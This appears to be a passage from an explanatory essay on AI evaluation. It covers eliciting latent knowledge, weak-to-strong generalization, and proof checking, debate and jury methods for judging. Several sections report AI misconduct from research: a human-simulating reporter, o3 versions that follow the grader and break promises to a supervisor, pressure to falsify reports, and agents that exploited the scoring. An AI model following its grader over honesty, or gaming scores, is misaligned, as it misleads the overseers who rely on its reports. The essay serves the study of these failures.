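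### The diamond and the camera

An AI system operates the locks, alarms and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, computes what the vault's camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. The system then searches for plans whose videos people would approve.

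A search for plans that evaluators would approve might find one that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. But in this case the predictor must contain the information that the camera is showing a fake, because it has to account for the picture to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues ask how developers could get that information out.

They could add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple plans, where people can be sure what happened, and hope it also answers correctly about complicated ones.

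Two kinds of reporter would fit this training data. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
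| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, because people would mislabel the third. Both reporters get those cases right, so the data does not favour either one. If people make predictable mistakes even on simple plans, the human simulator fits the data better because it also reproduces those mistakes.

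### Why more data may not separate them

The two reporters would agree on simple plans, even if developers added ten thousand more. To tell the reporters apart, developers need cases where viewers would be wrong but someone else has the correct answer.

A trusted person could create such cases by operating the vault, tampering with the camera in ways that viewers would miss, and then labelling the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover, and the operator uses one that the viewers happen not to think of. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get the answer wrong.

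But a reporter that simulates a very careful viewer, who checks all 100 flaws, would still answer correctly. It would fail only if a plan used something that no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's transistors, and nobody could label those cases. Better data is therefore useful, because the reporter has to imitate a more careful person, but it doesn't rule out imitation.

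### Which reporter is easier to learn?

When two rules fit the data equally well, training tends to find the one that is easier to learn. The direct translator seems easier to learn because it only has to locate a few things in the predictor, such as the diamond's position, while the human simulator needs a working model of how people interpret what they see.

However, the difficulty of the translator's task depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, picking out the diamond could take a complicated procedure, and a larger predictor could require an even more complicated one. The difficulty of simulating a person doesn't depend on the predictor's size, so the direct translator could lose its advantage as predictors become more capable.

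One proposed fix uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor calculates that the thief takes the diamond before it calculates what the camera will show afterwards. A direct translator can answer from the first result, but a human simulator needs the predicted video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters for relying on results that come late in the calculation.

Christiano and colleagues respond with a counterexample in which a thief tampers with the camera first, then takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can work out that the tampering succeeds, and so that people will believe the diamond is safe, before it works out whether the thief takes it. A reporter that predicts people's beliefs can therefore answer earlier than an honest one, so the penalty favours it.

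The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes a later contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One winner suggested penalising sudden changes of answer. If a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, it eventually goes up between two frames and the video no longer shows it going up. Hardly anything has changed in the room, but the human simulator's answer flips from "no" to "yes". But developers have to measure small changes inside the predictor, and these can mean large changes in the world, just as inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too.

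Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe even one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples are good reasons not to rely on these methods as guarantees, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### Might the correct answer be the simpler rule?

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* replies that a model trained on perfectly correct labels would more likely learn to work out the answer than to predict what people think. Even if the model reasoned much as people do, it would gain nothing from the extra step of predicting what they would say. The essay accepts that the more the labels reflect people's biases, the more a model gains by predicting what people think.

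Training rewards a model for imitating people's shared mistakes, but not their random slips. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong because of one misconception. A model that predicts what people would say can match all 1,000 labels, while one that always answers correctly matches 980. That gain might be too small for training to favour full imitation of people. But the model could also learn to answer correctly except where the misconception applies, which may be easier than learning either of the other two strategies.

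A more serious obstacle, according to the essay, is that a reporter could aim at the truth but work everything out from the video, without using the predictor's information. It would learn to reason only as well as it needed to for questions that people can answer. It would then miss the hidden theft because it didn't know about it, even though it wasn't simulating anybody. To get the right answer, it has to use what the predictor has already worked out.

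### Strong models with weak supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what real models learn from a less capable evaluator. They used a small language model, the supervisor, in place of the human evaluator. They trained the supervisor on correct labels and had it label new examples, then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and called its performance the ceiling.

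Their main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's verdicts would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

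Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task:

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions, on subjects such as science and ethics | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% in the best case |
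| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor |
| Predicting which chatbot reply raters preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the replies without the ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

The third task, which developers perform when they build a reward model, had the worst results. The students recovered little of the missing agreement with raters. The "correct" labels were also raters' choices, so this result doesn't show how well the students recognised good replies. Burns and colleagues leave open why this task was so much harder than the language questions.

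### Did the students copy their supervisors' mistakes?

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by counting how often a student gave the same answer as its supervisor, both overall and on the questions the supervisor got wrong. After ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have repeated some of its mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller ones, although both were trained to match the supervisor.

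The mistakes also tended to come later in training. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which developers lack in the situation the experiment is meant to represent.

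The most successful remedy for the language questions changed what the student had to match:

target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's label + *α* × student's own yes/no answer

For the largest students, *α* rose to 0.75 early in training, so the student's own answer counted three times as much as the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method relies on the student's own answers being good, and it sometimes made the student worse when the student was only slightly stronger than the supervisor.

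Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake the supervisor made while keeping the number of mistakes the same. Random mistakes did little harm, as expected from the mathematics of noisy labels. When the student could easily reproduce the supervisor's answers, it hardly improved on them. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's opinion to the question, so the student only had to repeat it. The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence method.

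That test may be the most relevant to human evaluators. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so people's mistakes may be much easier for them to predict than a smaller model's. Burns and colleagues warn that their main results could be too optimistic for this reason. The models had also probably seen people answer similar questions before the experiment began, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out.

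### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to rely less on the supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a classifier estimates whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly, and training uses the weak label only when it seems necessary. This method did better than earlier ones, though the strong and weak models in the experiments differed only in size.

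*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained models on their own labels instead of human ones. On a task at which language models are much better than people, the trained model was right 80% of the time, the same as when trained on correct labels. People were right 60% of the time, and training on their labels did not bring out the model's full ability.

The method works only if the model already has the right concept. The researchers showed this by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and asking the model which poems were better. The method failed because the model could not have guessed this preference from what it had learned about good poetry. When the standard is an evaluator's own taste, someone has to ask the evaluator what they prefer.

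Another danger is that the method finds a concept other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind, along with methods that train on easy questions to get correct answers to hard ones. The tests used data where something unrelated to truth stood out. All the methods did worse, and combining several models only partly helped. The methods were also often overconfident on questions of value. The paper concludes that earlier tests, which used tidier data, may have made such methods look too good. What most people believe could also stand out to a language model, which would make the human simulator's answer easy to find.

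In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. Two researchers had spent seven days on four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. The agents, running Claude, reached 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. But according to a technical post from Anthropic, the agents also exploited the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated, and The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. The share of the gap recovered is also a score, and a high score on a single pair of models is weak evidence that a method works generally.

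### Setting the grader against the developer

In all these experiments, researchers could check the student's answers against correct ones. They can't use that check to find out why a model behaves well, because a model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Telling the model that the grader's opinion has changed isn't a reliable test either, because the model may recognise the test and respond to being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

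Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed what models had learned about the grader before the test began. Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the method in detail. A language model wrote thousands of articles, style guides and other documents about a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's automated grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code, while users or OpenAI's leaders prefer single ones. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never showed an AI following either preference, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

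gap = rate of double quotes when the grader rewards them − rate of double quotes when the grader rewards single quotes

If a model uses double quotes 70% of the time by default, both copies will do so and the gap will be zero. If one copy uses them 90% of the time and the other 50%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The documents need to describe two parties who disagree. A model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this in an early trial, where a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders adopted a coding style from a fictional EU law because it concluded that the leaders must endorse the law. If the documents state that users or leaders want the opposite, the model can't be following the grader to serve them.

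To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The gaps mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one of these models and from 2 to 15 for the other.

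### Later versions of o3

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leaders or the EU. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed much less. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions just absorbed the documents better. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

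Quotation marks are harmless, so they also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demand honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

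| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time after the second set of documents, so it might have scored well on an ordinary honesty test. Its results after the first set show how much of that honesty depended on the grader. The late version also responded more strongly than the early one in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

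These tests concern whose wishes a model follows. They don't involve a fact that the model has and the grader can't see, so they are only indirect evidence of what a reporter would say about the missing diamond. A model that follows the grader would have a reason to give whatever answer the grader will accept, but nobody tested that here.

The method also has weaknesses. Training on the documents creates a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs about the grader. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than it did before the training, perhaps because they discuss honesty so much. The documents about the grader may also be more convincing than those about the leaders. That could inflate any single gap, though it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew between versions of the same model.

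The evidence for growth comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. If another model shows no gap, it may not tend to follow the grader, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs. More capable models could make this harder to settle if they learn to recognise planted beliefs.

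## How can a trained judge be made better than the verdicts it learned from?

A system learns evaluators' shared mistakes from the labels it trains on. Developers can replace those labels with something closer to the correct answer, help the evaluators give better verdicts, or choose more carefully whose verdicts to use.

### Training on the patient's pain

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain from osteoarthritis than other patients do, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress. Or the grading system, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, may miss damage that causes pain.

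Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained an image model on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain score the patient had reported for each knee, rather than the radiologist's grade. Because the model gets only the X-ray, it can learn only the part of pain that is visible in the image. Stress may raise a patient's score, but if it leaves no trace in the image, its effect is noise to the model.

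They then tested the model on 1,295 other patients, among whom Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade, but 6.1 points among those with the same predicted pain. The table shows how much of each gap the two measures explained.

| Gap in reported pain | Radiologist's grade | Model trained on pain |
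|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

So much of the unexplained pain seems to come from something in the knee that the grade leaves out. A model trained to match the radiologists' grades would have left it out too. The choice of patients in the training data also mattered. When Pierson and colleagues removed all Black patients, the model explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did. With equally large training sets that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much as the grade.

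The New York bail model also had a target other than the evaluators' verdicts, in its case missed court dates. But a new target can introduce new errors. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained simple models to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoids beer. Given one patient who avoids it and one who doesn't, the model ranked them correctly 73% of the time. A knee doesn't directly show whether someone drinks beer, so the model must have used incidental features of the images that correlate with drinking habits. According to Dartmouth Health, whose researchers led the study, the X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied Pierson and colleagues' data.

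A pain model could take similar shortcuts, for example by recognising which clinic took the picture. Pierson and colleagues found no sign that their model depended on one clinic's images, and it still predicted pain among patients of the same race or income. That makes a shortcut less likely, but they couldn't identify the features the model uses. The model explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Using it to help select patients for knee replacement would have raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%, but nobody has tested whether those patients would benefit.

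### Proofs that a program can check

For some tasks, developers don't need evaluators' verdicts. For example, mathematicians can write theorems and proofs in a computer language called Lean, and a program checks that every step follows. If developers reward a model only when its proof passes this check, the model's surest way to get the reward is to find a real proof.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes training Google DeepMind's AlphaProof this way. According to Nature Asia, AlphaProof practised on 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean. A newer model from the French company Mistral AI also trained by submitting proofs to Lean and revising them after each failure. *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), the company's report, says the model solved 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an American competition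 for undergraduates.

Lean also shows where a failed proof first goes wrong, so developers can reward the sound steps before the error. Kim and Yun (2026) tried this on small models in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's success rate on competition problems rose from 56.7% to 59.2%, but its rate on undergraduate mathematics didn't improve (19.1% before, 19.0% after).

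The same check is useful after training. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol working on each problem until a checking program accepted its proof or the money ran out. The model settled eight of 236 targets from a public collection of unsolved problems written in Lean. No evaluator knew the answers beforehand, so a system trained to predict evaluators would have had nothing to imitate.

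When a computer checks a proof, people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Moalla and colleagues' system "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved, because whoever translated it into Lean had left out a condition. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog's guide to claims about Lean-checked proofs, gives a smaller example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a translation that doesn't exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People can discover mistakes like these because a false statement can be disproved. A translation that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous, because its proof will pass the check and people may believe the harder theorem has been proved.

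Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which can be a big job. Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code, and in roughly 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. (Three papers have since been retracted over a sign error, all of them among those without Lean code.)

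Tests of computer programs are weaker than proofs because they cover only the inputs someone tried. A program that gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs will pass 20 random tests 82% of the time (0.99^20). Training makes this worse by favouring whatever passes, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. A proof that a program sorts correctly covers every list, though people must still have defined "sorts" properly.

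Rubrics are weaker still, because an evaluator has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion. "Does the essay address the main counterargument?" is a narrower question than "Is the essay good?" and may get more consistent answers. But if graders share a wrong idea of what the main counterargument is, the rubric won't correct it.

### Giving the judge a critic

When no program can check an answer, developers can try to make the evaluator's job easier. One method, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a debate in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an answer will recognise it when the other model points it out.

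In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a looser version of debate, in which neither debater has to defend a position it judges to be wrong. A strong model, the proposer, answers a question. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees, and both then argue their case over two rounds. A weaker model judges from the question, answer and arguments whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the proposer argues.

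The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers or tests. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge's verdicts with F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers so that a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the transcripts to see whether judges had worked through the answer themselves. The last column gives the share of the correct verdicts they reviewed in which the judge had done so.

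| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic | Judge checked the answer, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
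| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the sizes are less certain than the pattern.

Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones, since a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat the flaw. But the critics' own mistakes were mostly endorsements of wrong answers, and the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critics'. A judge who relies on such a critic will probably keep accepting the wrong answers that fooled the critic.

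In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were testimony. Because both problems occurred in the same pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer labelling answers could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the debate. On another programming benchmark, the critiques also exposed tests that didn't match the task description.

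Experiments with human judges have also had mixed results. Elasky and colleagues cite two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in which debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate has done better when the judge can't see the text, which suggests that some of its benefit comes from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacks.

All five pairings used tasks with known answers, and developers need some known answers to check whether their critic is better than their judge. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any model on the improved verdicts. If developers rewarded a critic for winning the judge over, it might learn to persuade instead of finding real faults.

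### Choosing whose verdicts count

A critic can help a judge find a mistake, but people can disagree without either side being mistaken, for example about whether a comment is offensive. A system trained on the majority's verdict learns to give the majority's answer to such questions, even though nobody decided that it should.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make that decision explicit. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. When the ratings were split at 1 ("slightly toxic"), two people who had rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time. The researchers trained a model to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would score a new comment. A developer then fills 12 jury seats by specifying, say, six women and six men, or four Black jurors. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the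 predicted scores within each jury, and uses the median of those averages as its verdict. It also shows how many juries would have ruled the other way.

Suppose the model predicts that raters in one group would give a comment an average score of 0.6 and raters in another would give it 1.8. A jury with nine members from the first group and three from the second averages 0.9, so the comment stays up. With six from each, the average is 1.2 and the comment comes down.

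The jury model's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. For Black raters, the standard model's error was 1.12 and the jury model's was 0.65. A version that used a rater's groups but not the rater's own record had an error of 0.81. People in the same group therefore differ a good deal, and one simulated "Black juror" or "conservative juror" would misrepresent many of them.

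Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to choose juries, and sixteen chose usable ones. The share of non-White jurors on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. Using the juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions. Raters had disagreed more often about the comments whose verdict changed (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

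The jurors' votes are still predictions, and in the later PERSONAJUDGE experiment language models predicted individual raters poorly. The results don't conflict, because Gordon and colleagues used a different task and had at least 20 ratings from each person. But a developer should check that the simulated jurors vote as the real ones do.

Someone also has to choose the jury, because the model can't. A developer could pick jurors who share a prejudice, and the system would apply it. Gordon and colleagues want developers to make the choice openly, with the people it affects, and to publish the jury's composition so that others can object. They warn that a company might use the jury to avoid blame, and insist that the organisation deploying the system remains accountable for its decisions. That seems right, because the organisation decides who sits on the jury and what happens to the comment.

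For questions of fact, the organisation should choose evaluators for their knowledge rather than the groups they represent. No mix of jurors could have worked out from Horizon's figures alone whether money was missing from Seema Misra's branch.

### Testing on the cases people get wrong

To test whether any of these remedies has worked, developers need cases where the usual verdict is known to be wrong. They can look for convictions that a court later quashed, diagnoses that a later examination overturned, or popular answers that a reliable source contradicts. They can also create cases by planting errors, as the organisers of AAAI-26 did in published papers.

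Each test case should be one where several evaluators made the same mistake. If developers collect one person's wrong verdicts, many will be slips that a second person would have avoided, and a system could do well just by removing that noise. Developers also have to keep the test cases out of the training data and establish the correct answers independently. They can't hand most of that work to a language-model grader unless it is clearly more accurate than the system it grades.

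The test also needs cases that evaluators usually get right, because a system that always contradicted them would get a perfect score on the cases they usually get wrong. In this invented example, each system answers 100 yes/no cases of each kind. The last two columns estimate its results in everyday use, assuming the usual verdict is wrong 10% of the time.

| System | Correct where the usual verdict is right | Correct where the usual verdict is wrong | Everyday agreement with the usual verdict | Everyday accuracy |
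|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual verdict itself | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Close imitator | 98% | 4% | 97.8% | 88.6% |
| Departs at random in a tenth of cases | 90% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| Improved judge | 94% | 60% | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| Always contradicts | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The improved judge's everyday accuracy is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 60% = 90.6%. In the agreement column, it scores about the same as the system that departs at random, and both score below the imitator. But it corrects 60 of the evaluators' 100 mistakes, while the system that departs at random corrects only ten. The improved judge also errs on six of the 100 cases that evaluators get right. Because those cases are nine times as common in everyday use, its overall accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points higher than the evaluators'.

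With 100 misjudged cases, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so a lead that small could easily disappear. The lead also depends on the assumption that evaluators are wrong in 10% of everyday cases. If they were wrong in only 5%, the improved judge would be right 92.3% of the time and the evaluators 95%. Developers can estimate the true share by establishing the correct answers to a random sample of everyday cases. They can't estimate it from the collection of known mistakes, which includes only those that somebody has already found.
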